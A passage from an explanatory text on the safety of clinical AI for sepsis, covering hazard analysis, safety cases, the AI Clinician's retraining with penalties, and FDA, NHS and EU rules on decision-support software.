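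SCREEN required a nurse and a doctor to acknowledge each alert, and flagged patients in the screening group had a median of three alerts. Based on the trial's estimate of benefit, staff responded to about 30 flagged patients for each death avoided. The TREWS analysis cannot provide a comparable figure because it included only patients who had sepsis. It therefore left out any tests, antibiotics and staff time that other patients received because of false alerts.

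## Hazard analysis and the safety case

The SCREEN trial found increases in *C. difficile* infection and kidney treatment only after thousands of patients had stayed on wards with the alert. Hazard analysis is meant to identify possible harms before a system reaches patients. A hazard is a state of the system or its use that could lead to patient harm, such as a display that shows one patient's score beside another patient's name.

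The analysis starts with how staff will use the system, because the same software can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. A sepsis model that misses 40% of cases does little damage if nurses still screen every patient, but much more if the hospital stops that screening because it has bought the model. Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, therefore mapped the clinical workflow around a treatment tool before they looked for hazards. They recommend involving front-line staff from the mapping stage onwards.

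### One hazard from cause to control

Suppose a hospital is analysing a sepsis alert. The harm is that a patient dies or suffers permanent damage because treatment started late. The hazard is that the patient has sepsis, the system shows no alert, and staff therefore assume they can wait. The description includes the staff's response because a nurse may already have called the doctor even though the system missed the case.

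The team then looks for causes in every part of the system and proposes a control for each one.

| Part | Possible cause | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Data | An oximeter reads too high, or nobody has taken a temperature | Prompt staff for missing or old readings, and check doubtful ones |
| Guideline | The encoded rule never asks about infection because the known readings score too low | Test the rule on every combination of inputs |
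| Model | The patient's score stays below the alert threshold | Choose the threshold after a silent trial on local patients |
| Display | A low score and a missing score look the same | State which one applies, and show the age of the readings |
| User | A nurse delays the next observations because there was no alert | Keep a minimum observation schedule that the alert cannot relax |

Next, the team estimates how likely the harm is. The American Medical Association's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* reports that the Johns Hopkins system, TREWS, identified 82% of 9,805 sepsis cases, so it missed about 18%. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 patients with sepsis a year and its alert misses the same share. Suppose also that staff put off reassessing a tenth of the missed patients because no alert appeared, and that the delay kills or permanently harms one in 20 of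 those:

1,000 × 0.18 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.9, or about one serious harm a year

If the alert missed 40% of cases, the answer would be two. The miss rate comes from a study, but the other two figures are guesses, because nobody has measured how often a silent sepsis alert falsely reassures ward staff. The calculation leaves out patients whom staff would have overlooked without the system, since the alert's silence did not cause those delays.

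Teams usually place such estimates on a grid. *Improving safety claims in digital health interventions* describes a typical grid as having five levels of likelihood and five of severity. In one common version, the team multiplies the two scores. Death scores 5 for severity, and an event expected once a year might score 3 for likelihood, which gives a risk of 15 out of 25. The result depends on whose patients the team counts, because one serious harm a year at each of 700 hospitals is nearly two a day for the company that supplies them all.

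The controls might lower the likelihood to 2, but they leave the severity at 5, because late treatment is as dangerous as before. The remaining risk is 2 × 5 = 10. Controls can also create hazards. A system that prompts nurses for every missing temperature will interrupt them more often, and they may start to dismiss both its prompts and its sepsis alerts.

Someone then has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) suggests basing the standard for acceptable risk on the performance of an existing system, published safety standards, and the views of people who know the setting. For a sepsis alert, the existing system is the hospital's current way of recognising sepsis. A risk of 10 may be acceptable if the alert finds many patients whom staff now miss, but not if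 it mostly flags patients they are already treating.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Jia and colleagues note that Britain's defence, nuclear and railway industries must produce one. The people who write it break a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each directly. Part of a safety case for the hazard above might look like this.

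| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Main claim | The alert does not make staff on this hospital's adult wards slower to recognise sepsis |
| Context | Adult inpatients, with observations at least every four hours |
| Argument | Silence can delay care only if staff misread it or check patients less often because of it |
| Claim about the display | Staff can tell a low score from a missing one |
| Evidence | A test in which ward nurses interpret sample screens |
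| Claim about routine | Nurses take observations on time whether or not an alert appears |
| Evidence | Observation times before and during a pilot |
| Assumption | The record stores the time of measurement, not the time of entry |

Safety engineers often draw this structure as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which gives claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions different shapes. A reviewer can then challenge a particular link. For example, the current Epic model's sensitivity of 60% at the University of Michigan would be poor evidence for a claim about all patients with sepsis, because the figure excludes patients who had no usable score.

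A safety case can look thorough and still be wrong, especially if the people writing it set out to justify a decision already made. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire in flight, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it already assumed the Nimrod was safe. A hospital can guard against this by asking someone outside the project to look for evidence against each claim.

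### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS is a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a machine-learning model. Hawkins and colleagues developed it at the University of York and published the first version in February 2021. It has six stages, shown below with invented examples for a sepsis alert.

| Stage | What the team does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety assurance scoping | Decides which safety requirements of the whole system fall to the model | The model must warn staff about patients whose sepsis they have not recognised |
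| Safety requirements | Turns these into targets that a test can measure | Sensitivity of at least 75% before the first antibiotic order, in patients of every skin tone |
| Data management | Specifies, collects and checks the data | Enough patients with dark skin, and laboratory results filed under the time they became available |
| Model learning | Trains the model and tests it during development | A record of which models the team tried and why it chose one |
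| Model verification | Checks whether the finished model meets the targets | Tests on patients whose records played no part in training |
| Model deployment | Connects the model to the rest of the system and tests them together | A silent trial on the hospital's live data |

Each stage ends with a written argument that becomes part of the safety case, and a poor result can send the team back to an earlier stage. For example, if the model misses too many patients with dark skin during verification, the team may need more data or have to reconsider whether its target is achievable.

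The most distinctive work is in the second stage, which turns a clinical or practical need into a requirement that a model can be tested against. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that must identify pedestrians at a crossing when it is 50 metres away. For the model, this becomes a requirement that no box it draws around a pedestrian in an image be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. An equivalent requirement for sepsis is harder to write because hospitals disagree about what counts as sepsis and when it begins. A model could meet a target under Sepsis-3 and fail it under the Adult Sepsis Event definition.

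AMLAS covers only the model. It takes the safety requirements for the whole system as given, so if the hospital's hazard analysis never considered false reassurance, a team could complete all six stages without addressing it. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* criticises this kind of approach for not fully covering how clinicians and AI work together. Hawkins and colleagues tell teams to consider human oversight and automation bias when they divide up the safety requirements, but that advice is only a note within the first stage, and the method includes no way to measure either.

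### What DCB0129 and DCB0160 require

In England, two NHS standards divide responsibility for safety between the maker of a health IT system and the organisation that uses it. DCB0129 requires manufacturers to manage clinical risks throughout development, keep safety documents, and appoint a clinical safety officer. DCB0160 requires hospitals and other care organisations to assess and manage the risks of installing and using the system. Jia and colleagues report that complying with the two standards requires a safety case.

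The manufacturer can reduce the risk of false reassurance by making a missing score look different from a low one. But it cannot ensure that a ward has enough nurses to take observations on time, or know that the hospital plans to stop its old sepsis screening. So a hospital that only files the manufacturer's safety case has not assessed its own risks.

The current versions are DCB0129 4.2 and DCB0160 3.2, both from 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. The review explains that health and care bodies only have to "have regard to" these versions, which means considering them seriously, although NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells developers that compliance is "legally required". Changes to the law in July 2025 and February 2026 replaced the duty to have regard with a duty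 to comply and extended it to IT suppliers. NHS England expects to use these powers in future versions of the standards.

The revised standards may also deal more directly with AI. In 11 focus groups held in 2025, manufacturers, care providers and safety officers supported keeping the standards mandatory, but said the current versions lacked requirements for AI governance and needed stronger ones for monitoring after installation. NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management* gives 11 September 2026 as the closing date for the consultation on the revisions.

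### The AI Clinician

The AI Clinician, a program from Imperial College London, recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors for intensive-care patients with sepsis. It does not diagnose sepsis, so its results are not evidence of how accurate sepsis alerts are. Its safety assessment is still a useful example because the researchers published the steps from identifying a hazard to redesigning the model.

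The program uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns which actions bring the most reward over time. The first version, from 2018, based the reward only on whether a patient was alive 90 days after entering intensive care. Yan Jia, a safety researcher at York, identified a hazard when she examined the system. It had no fixed rules to stop it from recommending obviously dangerous doses (University of York, *Rewards and reprimands*, 2022).

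Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, used expert opinion and earlier research to define four hazards, each involving too much or too little of one or both treatments. They turned each hazard into an unsafe scenario that a program could find in patients' records. Two of the scenarios include central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, which roughly indicates how much fluid is in the circulation.

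| Unsafe scenario | Patient's condition | Decisions at risk | Clinicians' unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | Mean arterial pressure below 55 mm Hg | 29,089 | 15,630 (53.7%) |
| B: highest vasopressor dose, above 0.65 µg/kg/min | Mean arterial pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C: no fluid | Mean arterial pressure of 55 or below and central venous pressure of 5 or below | 661 | 356 (53.8%) |
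| D: highest fluid dose, above 240 mL an hour | Mean arterial pressure of 75 or above, over 10 L of accumulated fluid and central venous pressure of 15 or above | 9,409 | 3,517 (37.4%) |

The records contained 984,269 decision points. In scenarios A, B and D, the original AI Clinician recommended fewer unsafe treatments than clinicians had given. In scenario C, which had only 661 relevant decisions, the difference could have been due to chance.

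Some of the clinicians' choices that the study counts as unsafe were probably reasonable. In scenario A, clinicians were more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated when the patient had a low SOFA score and low lactate, so they may have judged that the patient was coping well. A patient with a brain haemorrhage may need unusually high blood pressure, which would trigger scenario B. Festor and colleagues tried to exclude patients near the end of life whom staff had decided not to treat, but acknowledge that some remained. Such cases make clinicians look less safe than they were. They also distort the comparison with the AI, which lacked the information that justified those choices.

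#### Retraining with penalties

The researchers then retrained the model with an additional rule: any decision that matched an unsafe scenario cost 30 points. The training method, Q-learning, estimates the long-term value of each possible dose in each patient state:

value of a dose = reward now + γ × value of the best choice at the next step

Here γ determines how much later rewards count. The model recommends the dose with the highest value. If it values an unsafe dose at 70 and a safe one at 62, a penalty of 30 reduces the unsafe dose's value to 40, and the model switches to the safe one. If the original values were 95 and 60, the model would still recommend the unsafe dose, because its value after the penalty would be 65. Festor and colleagues found by trial and error that a penalty of 30 was large enough to change the model's recommendations.

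| Source of decisions | Unsafe decisions | Share of all decisions | Change from clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.2% | – |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.0% | −7% |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.9% | −12% |

Retraining removed 1,150 of the original model's 20,079 unsafe recommendations, or about 6%. The retrained model did significantly better than the original in three scenarios. It also recommended low doses of vasopressors more often, perhaps to correct low blood pressure that would otherwise have gone untreated.

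The published total for clinicians may be wrong. The counts for the four scenarios add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more. One decision can fit two scenarios, so the figures could differ without an error, but if 22,489 is the correct total, the retrained model's reduction is 16% instead of 12%.

A more serious limitation is that the counts come from the training data. The model had already been penalised for unsafe decisions in those records, so new patients would provide a stronger test. The study also did not examine whether patients fared worse after decisions it had labelled unsafe.

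Festor and colleagues say that the changes improved safety without significantly compromising performance. They measured performance as the total reward each policy would earn, estimated from the stored records. The median was 99.5 for the original model, 90 for the retrained model and 0 for clinicians. Part of the fall from 99.5 to 90 is expected because the retrained model could lose points for unsafe decisions. But if survival added 100 points and death subtracted 100, as in the 2018 version, a value of 99.5 would mean that almost every patient survived. That is not believable for intensive-care patients with sepsis, so these estimates are weak evidence that either model would treat patients better than clinicians do.

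### The doctor as a safety barrier

A doctor reviews every dose that the AI Clinician recommends, so an unsafe recommendation harms a patient only if the doctor accepts it. Safety engineers can show this in a barrier diagram, which lists the safeguards in order between a fault and the harm it could cause. If the safeguards fail independently, the chance that the fault gets past all of them is the product of their failure rates.

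The 2022 study measured how often the AI Clinician recommended an unsafe dose, but not how often a doctor would catch one. At the retrained model's rate of 1.9%, a doctor who caught nine in ten unsafe recommendations would let through about two per 1,000 recommendations, while one who caught half would let through nearly ten. BMJ Future Health (2026) calls it a "fragile assumption" that busy clinicians can care for patients and also reliably correct a complex system's errors.

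*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) measured this barrier in a simulated intensive-care ward like the one in the eye-tracking study described earlier, with an experimenter playing the nurse. The doctors prescribed fluids and vasopressors, saw a recommendation that was either safe or deliberately unsafe, and could then change their prescription. They rejected 92% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones.

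With these figures, the retrained model would make about 19 unsafe recommendations in every 1,000, and doctors would accept one or two of them. Doctors would also reject about 280 safe recommendations. Those rejections need not harm anyone, because the doctor's own plan may be just as good, but they reduce whatever benefit the system offers.

The 92% is probably too high for ordinary practice. The doctors knew that researchers were watching, had only one patient to think about, and chose a dose before they saw the AI's. Jia and colleagues had also proposed that doctors decide first in early trials, so that researchers could see how the advice changed doctors' decisions, but expected hospitals to drop this step once they trusted the system. A safety case that relied on the 92% would then need new evidence, because doctors who see the recommendation first may be less likely to reject it.

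The figure also cannot fill the gap in the analysis of false reassurance. A doctor can question an extreme dose, but has nothing to question when a sepsis alert fails to fire. The breast-screening readers described earlier did worse with the AI than alone on cancers it had missed, which suggests that people are a much weaker barrier when a system misses something than when it suggests an extreme dose.

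Barriers do not always fail independently. If an oximeter reads too high, the model gives the patient a lower risk score, and the nurse sees the same reassuring oximeter reading. Multiplying the separately measured failure rates of the model and the nurse would then understate the risk that both fail. A control that uses different information, such as an arterial blood sample, gives better protection than a second look at the same reading.

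### Whether rules could replace the model

A sceptic could object that if experts can write rules that define every safe decision, a hospital could use those rules instead of the AI.

Experts can often agree on what is clearly dangerous without knowing what is best. According to the University of York article, nobody knows the ideal dose of fluid for a particular patient with sepsis, but giving more to someone who already has far too much is harmful. It compares the unsafe scenarios to a self-driving car reversing into a wall. A car that never does this may still be unsafe, but it is safer than one that does.

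The study's figures support this answer. The four at-risk groups together cover at most 16% of the decision points, so no rule limits what to prescribe at the other 84% or more. When a rule does apply, it still leaves most options open. The model chooses among 25 dose combinations, with five levels for each of two treatments, and banning the highest vasopressor dose leaves 20.

This shows that rules leave some choices that a model could make, but not that the AI Clinician makes them well. A hospital could leave those choices to doctors, as it does now. The case for adding the model depends on evidence that it improves the choices, and the estimates from stored records do not provide that evidence.

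The objection does expose a weakness in relying on penalties alone. After retraining, the model still made 18,929 recommendations that simple rules could identify as unsafe. A program that checked each recommendation against the four scenarios before displaying it could block all 18,929. The penalties would still be useful, because they teach the model to prefer another treatment, whereas blocking alone would leave the doctor with no recommendation. Blocking would sometimes remove a justified recommendation, such as a high vasopressor dose for the patient with a brain haemorrhage, but the doctor could still prescribe the treatment.

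A sepsis alert could combine rules with a model in the same way. For example, it could alert staff to any patient with suspected infection, a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg and a lactate above 4 mmol/L, whatever the model's score. Such a rule would prevent the system from missing a patient who is obviously very ill, but the model would still be needed to detect early sepsis.

### A flaw that tests on stored records can miss

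In June 2026, *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* reported a flaw in how researchers commonly prepare data for treatment models. They divide the record into equal blocks of time, four hours long in the original AI Clinician, and treat each block as one decision. But doctors change doses at irregular times, perhaps 20 minutes after a sudden fall in blood pressure or six hours after a stable review.

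Suppose a doctor raises a vasopressor dose at 09:10, sees little effect and raises it again at 09:40. If the data are divided into four-hour blocks, both changes fall in the block from 08:00 to 12:00 and are treated as one decision. A model trained on such blocks learns which dose works best if the next decision comes exactly four hours later. At the bedside, the next decision may come after half an hour or seven hours, and the recommended dose may be wrong in either case.

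The study, a simulated trial, found that models trained this way can adapt poorly when the timing of decisions varies. Standard tests on stored records cannot detect the problem if researchers have divided the test data into the same blocks, because the test then repeats the artificial schedule used in training. The paper warns that overly optimistic test results could lead researchers to start a clinical trial too early, and recommends methods that keep the natural intervals between decisions.

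The four unsafe scenarios would not reveal this fault either. They check whether a dose is dangerous for the patient's condition at one moment, but a moderate dose can become dangerous if nobody reviews it for seven hours. A hazard analysis of the workflow could catch the problem by examining the effects of early and late reviews. The team could then require both a limit on how long each recommendation stays on the screen and a test with irregular decision times.

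## What regulators require before these systems are sold

A hospital can analyse the hazards on its own wards, but it rarely sees how a manufacturer built and tested a model. A regulator can demand that evidence before the product goes on sale. In the United States this is the FDA's job, but in 2016 Congress decided that some clinical decision support software is not a medical device, so companies can sell it without FDA review.

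### The four criteria for exemption

The exemption comes from the 21st Century Cures Act. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets it. Software must meet all four of these criteria:

1. Its maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a device that tests samples such as blood, or a pattern or signal from a system that measures the body.
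2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information about a patient, or general medical information such as a clinical guideline.
3. Its purpose is to support or give recommendations to a healthcare professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

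The FDA issued this guidance on 6 January 2026 to replace a 2022 version, and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. The guidance is not legally binding. Its long list of examples is often more informative than its definitions.

| Software | FDA's position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Matches a patient's diagnosis to current treatment guidelines | Exempt if the clinician can review the basis | Uses ordinary medical information and is not urgent |
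| Alerts staff to a life-threatening condition such as sepsis or stroke | Device | Fails criteria 3 and 4: gives a specific diagnostic output for an urgent decision |
| Alerts staff to deterioration, using hourly oximeter and heart-rate readings | Device | Fails all four: also analyses a pattern |
| Predicts a hospital stay for heart failure, using daily heart rate, oxygen saturation or blood pressure | Device | Fails criteria 3 and 4 |
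| Estimates the size of a heart attack from repeated troponin tests over 24 hours | Device | Fails criteria 1, 2 and 3 |

The FDA therefore treats a sepsis alert as a device even if it contains no learned model and follows a published guideline exactly. The pseudo-code for the NICE rule would count as a device in the United States because its output is an instruction to assess a patient urgently. A program that only showed a doctor the relevant treatment guideline for a diagnosis already in the record could be exempt.

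### Signals, patterns and occasional readings

Software that analyses the heart's electrical trace to calculate a heart rate or detect an abnormal rhythm fails criterion 1. But if a clinician has already read the trace and written "atrial fibrillation" in the report, software can use that finding as medical information. The FDA notes that it has regulated image- and signal-analysis products as devices for many years. The distinction is also practical, because a doctor can compare a potassium result with a guideline but can't easily check how software filtered a waveform.

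The FDA defines a pattern as multiple, sequential or repeated measurements of a signal or from a system that acquires signals. Routine vital signs taken at separate clinical encounters generally do not form a pattern by themselves. A single laboratory glucose result is medical information, while readings from a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern.

The agency accepts that these cases lie on a continuum, and gives no minimum interval between readings. Its examples are only a rough guide. Hourly oximeter readings count as a pattern, but daily readings of heart rate and blood pressure apparently do not, because the FDA lists only criteria 3 and 4 as reasons for regulating the heart failure software. Several troponin tests within 24 hours count as a pattern even though each is an ordinary laboratory result, but daily results from a standard panel of blood tests do not. Ward observations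 every four to eight hours fall between these examples.

This uncertainty affects temporal abstraction. A program that reports "blood pressure falling for two hours" combines several results, so it is more likely to fail criterion 1 than a program that only checks whether the latest result is low. This is true even if a nurse could see the same fall on a chart. Removing trends to keep a product exempt would also remove these early warnings. The interval between readings rarely affects the legal status of sepsis alerts because they already fail criteria 3 and 4.

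### Single recommendations and risk scores

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software was a device if it gave one specific answer instead of a list of options, or if it gave a risk score or probability for a specific disease. The legal commentary *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that the FDA deleted both conditions in January 2026.

The FDA now says that it "intends to exercise enforcement discretion" if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. This means that it does not plan to enforce the device rules. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, takes this to mean that software with a single recommendation can be exempt. According to Gonzalez and Newberger, the software still fails criterion 3, but the FDA chooses not to regulate it. The FDA's wording supports their reading.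 The difference matters to manufacturers because the agency can withdraw its discretion without a change in the law.

One of the FDA's examples is software that suggests diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. It may show a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable", provided that a clinician reviews, revises and finalises the result. If the software wrongly rules out the alternatives, the doctor sees only one diagnosis when a list might have revealed the mistake.

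Whether the FDA regulates a risk score can depend on how far ahead the score predicts. The FDA does not plan to regulate software that predicts future heart problems from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It would regulate the same software if the prediction covered the next 24 hours or used genetic data with no established relevance. Under the new policy, software that estimates the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant can also go unregulated. The FDA does not specify where the limit lies between 24 hours and 90 days, so it is unclear whether a tool that predicts kidney failure within two weeks would be regulated.

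### Urgent decisions and automation bias

The FDA considers that software for an urgent decision fails criterion 4 because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. A better explanation would not make the software meet the criterion. The agency also says that automation bias increases in urgent situations, when people have less time to consider other information.

The FDA supports this with a single conference paper from 2004. Cooley calls the point controversial, since doctors make urgent decisions throughout their work and the paper predates the widespread use of smartphones. The paper's age is a weak objection, because newer experiments have found that clinicians follow wrong advice from medical AI. These experiments raise a more serious problem for the exemption, which is that having time to review a suggestion does not ensure that a clinician will spot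 its errors. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, wrong advice misled doctors even though they had time to check it.

For software that is not urgent, the FDA recommends several kinds of information to help clinicians review the advice:

- the intended use, users and patients
- the data the software needs and how to obtain them
- a plain-language account of how developers built and tested the algorithm, including on which patients
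- relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected values

Gonzalez and Newberger think the 2026 version of the FDA's guidance asks for less detail than the 2022 one, which will please companies that want to protect their algorithms. The FDA now also advises developers to avoid information overload and put the most important facts first. This advice is sensible for busy clinicians, but explanations still do not reliably protect against wrong suggestions.

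### The Sepsis ImmunoScore and its special controls

The FDA's specific rules for sepsis software date from 2 April 2024, when it authorised the Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by the American company Prenosis. Prenosis used the De Novo process, which is for new types of device with no similar product on the market. The ImmunoScore uses up to 22 values from a patient's record to calculate a risk score and place the patient in one of four risk categories. It is for patients whom a clinician already suspects of having sepsis and for whom a blood culture has been ordered.

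The decision put this type of software in class II, the middle of the FDA's three risk classes. It also set special controls, requirements that every later product of the same type must meet. The FDA (2024) identified four risks and matched each with measures to reduce it.

| Risk | Measures |
|---|---|
| The algorithm puts a patient in too high or too low a risk category, leading to unnecessary or delayed treatment | Clinical and non-clinical performance tests, software checks and hazard analysis, labelling, management after sale |
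| The model is biased or works poorly in the patients it is meant for | Clinical performance tests, labelling, management after sale |
| Users over-rely on the device or misinterpret its results | Human-factors assessment, labelling, information shown with the output |
| Data are missing or of poor quality, or the hardware is unsuitable | Clinical and non-clinical performance tests, software checks and hazard analysis, labelling, management after sale |

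The FDA listed clinical performance tests or management after sale for each of the four risks except over-reliance. A human-factors assessment must show that the intended users can use the device safely and interpret its results correctly. The assessment can reveal a confusing display, but a nurse may understand a "high risk" result and still follow it when it is wrong. The special controls do not require manufacturers to measure how often this happens.

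The labelling must state that the output should not be the sole basis for deciding whether a patient has sepsis. Such statements may not change what clinicians do, since those in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues seemed to disregard a similar one.

The controls on accuracy are more demanding. A manufacturer must test the software on representative patients, using data of the quality hospitals are likely to have. It must justify how it decided which patients had sepsis, use different data for training and testing, and report results for each study site and relevant demographic group. It must also give clinical reasons for its performance targets.

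The manufacturer must also test how the software handles imperfect data, by changing the inputs slightly to see whether the output stays stable and by analysing what happens when values are missing. If the software produces a risk score, a higher score must consistently mean a higher risk. These tests could catch some of the problems described earlier, such as a model that treats an untested patient as healthy.

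None of the special controls requires a trial showing that patients do better when clinicians use the software.

### The Bayesian Health clearance

On 30 April 2026 the FDA (2026) cleared the Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device, the successor to TREWS. The company used the 510(k) process, in which a manufacturer must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The comparison device was the ImmunoScore, which differs from the Bayesian Health device in several important ways.

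| | Sepsis ImmunoScore | Bayesian Health device |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Adults with suspected sepsis and an order for a blood culture | Adults in the emergency department or hospital, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis |
| Main inputs | The culture order and 22 values | 115 values, including medications, procedures and requests for specialist advice |
| Predictions | One | Repeated, within an hour of new data |
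| Output | A score and one of four risk categories | A flag reading "Sepsis Risk High" |

Doctors use the ImmunoScore to assess patients they are already worried about, and a low score might wrongly reassure them. The Bayesian Health device searches for patients who may not have worried anyone, so if it doesn't flag a patient, clinicians may not consider sepsis at all. The company nevertheless concludes in its summary that the differences between the two products raise no new questions about safety or effectiveness.

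#### How the study decided who had sepsis

The validation study covered 7,732 encounters with 7,298 adults at four American hospitals. A computer first labelled encounters as clearly non-septic if they showed no signs of infection and organ dysfunction caused by sepsis, using criteria that infectious-disease doctors had set in advance. Doctors who did not know the computer's results reviewed all the other encounters to decide whether the patient had sepsis and, if so, when it began.

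This process found sepsis in 233 encounters, or about 3%. It is more careful than using billing codes, and it does not require an order for a blood culture, so it could count a case that the treating doctor had missed. Its main weakness is that the computer might label a patient who has sepsis as clearly non-septic. The researchers had doctors review a sample of the encounters labelled this way, but the public summary does not report how many labels were wrong. If the computer had mislabelled 20 patients with sepsis and the device had flagged none of them, the device's measured success rate would be too high by about six percentage points.

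#### The missed target

The device flagged 185 of the 233 septic encounters at the right time, or 79.4% (95% confidence interval 74.2% to 84.6%). The FDA calls this figure "positive percent agreement" because it compares the device with doctors' judgement, but it is calculated the same way as sensitivity. The device did not flag 6,715 of the 7,499 encounters without sepsis, or 89.5% (88.8% to 90.2%).

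The study's target was for the lower end of both confidence intervals to exceed 80%. The result for patients without sepsis met this easily, but the result for patients with sepsis failed, with a lower end of 74.2% and a central estimate that was also below 80%. To pass, the device would have needed to catch about 198 of the 233 septic encounters (85%), 13 more than it did.

A flag counted as correct if it came within the 24 hours before or after sepsis began. The 79.4% therefore includes patients whose flag may have come too late to give any warning. Because the device also uses medication orders, some of those flags may have appeared after a doctor had started treatment. The summary does not give a separate figure for flags that came before sepsis began or before clinicians suspected it.

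#### Correct patients and correct flags

The share of correct alerts depends on whether one counts patient encounters or individual flags. There were 784 non-septic encounters with at least one flag (7,499 − 6,715). Adding the 185 septic encounters flagged at the right time gives 969.

| What is counted | Correct | Total | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged encounters | 185 | 969 | 19% |
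| Individual flags | 221 | 1,895 | 12% |

The total of 969 leaves out septic encounters flagged only at the wrong time. There were at most 48 of these, and including them all would lower the share to 18%.

Individual flags were correct less often than flagged encounters because false flags repeated more. The 185 successful encounters averaged 1.2 correct flags each. The other 1,674 flags came from encounters without sepsis, or from septic encounters at the wrong time. If nearly all of them came from the 784 encounters without sepsis, those encounters averaged about two each. A manager planning how many patients staff will need to assess could use the 19%, but a nurse who responds to every flag would find only 12% correct, with seven to eight false flags for each correct one.

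#### Clearance on the totality of evidence

According to the summary, the device missed its target, but "the totality of device performance", including the results for individual flags, established equivalence to the ImmunoScore. Sepsis was more common among the ImmunoScore's patients.

That difference is a good reason not to compare the two products' positive predictive values directly. If 20% of the patients had sepsis and the Bayesian Health device kept the same sensitivity and specificity, about 65% of the encounters it flagged would involve sepsis, instead of 19%. But the lower prevalence does not explain the missed target, because the share of septic patients that a device catches does not depend directly on prevalence. A better defence would be that sepsis is harder to spot in patients who have not yet worried a doctor, so the device should be expected to catch a smaller share of them.

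The FDA's special controls require a clinical justification for performance targets. If 80% was the minimum that made clinical sense, failing to meet it should have required a stronger explanation than the summary provides. The shortfall may not matter much in practice, because a device that catches 79% of cases is not obviously less useful than one that catches 80%, and a hospital may accept missing some cases in return for fewer false flags.

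The study found no statistically significant differences by race, gender, age or ethnicity, but it included so few septic encounters that it could easily have missed one. In a group with 35 septic encounters, for example, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points. The company had not validated the device in children, maternity patients, people who had undergone surgery in the previous 90 minutes, or trauma patients who were not yet stable.

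The summary also reports successful human-factors tests, but gives no figures for how users responded to wrong flags. It does not cite the TREWS mortality study as evidence, so the clearance is not an FDA finding that the device saves lives.

### The dispute over the 2026 changes

FDA commissioner Marty Makary said the January guidance would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Commentators disagree about how much it changes. The law firm Covington sees no fundamental shift towards deregulation in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), and Cooley calls the updates incremental. The insurer Medmarc, in *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*, says the rewrite significantly relaxes the rules.

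The commentators disagree partly because they have different products in mind. A hospital sepsis alert was a device under the FDA's 2022 policy and still is. The changes mainly help software that makes a single recommendation or calculates a longer-term risk from ordinary medical information.

Supporters of lighter rules can argue that the earlier guidance departed from the Cures Act, a complaint that Medmarc reports Senator Bill Cassidy made in 2024. The old policy could also have encouraged poor design, since a developer might add unlikely alternatives to a clear recommendation just to avoid regulation. The sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues produced no evidence that a list of options leads to better choices than a single recommendation.

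The opposing concern is that clinicians may trust software that nobody outside the company has checked. Gonzalez and Newberger agree that the FDA has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, but ask whether it now puts innovation ahead of patient safety. They warn that risk scores and likely diagnoses could harm patients if developers have not validated them properly. They note that the FDA did not seek public comment before making the changes, which is unusual for revisions of this size.

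The first Epic sepsis model was much less accurate in independent tests than the company had reported, which shows why outside checks matter. FDA review might not have kept such a model off the market, since the agency cleared Bayesian Health's device despite its missed target. But the clearance put the missed target and the 12% figure on the public record, where hospitals can read them before buying. The FDA recommends that makers of exempt software describe their validation results to users, but it does not review those results before the software is sold.

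### The European Union

In the EU, software that helps to diagnose individual patients is generally a medical device, and Rule 11 of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) sets its risk class. EU law has no equivalent exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can review.

| Class | Software covered by Rule 11 |
|---|---|
| I | Software that fits none of the categories below |
| IIa | Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, or monitors processes in the body |
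| IIb | Software that informs decisions that could cause serious deterioration or lead to surgery, or monitors vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger |
| III | Software that informs decisions that could cause death or irreversible deterioration |

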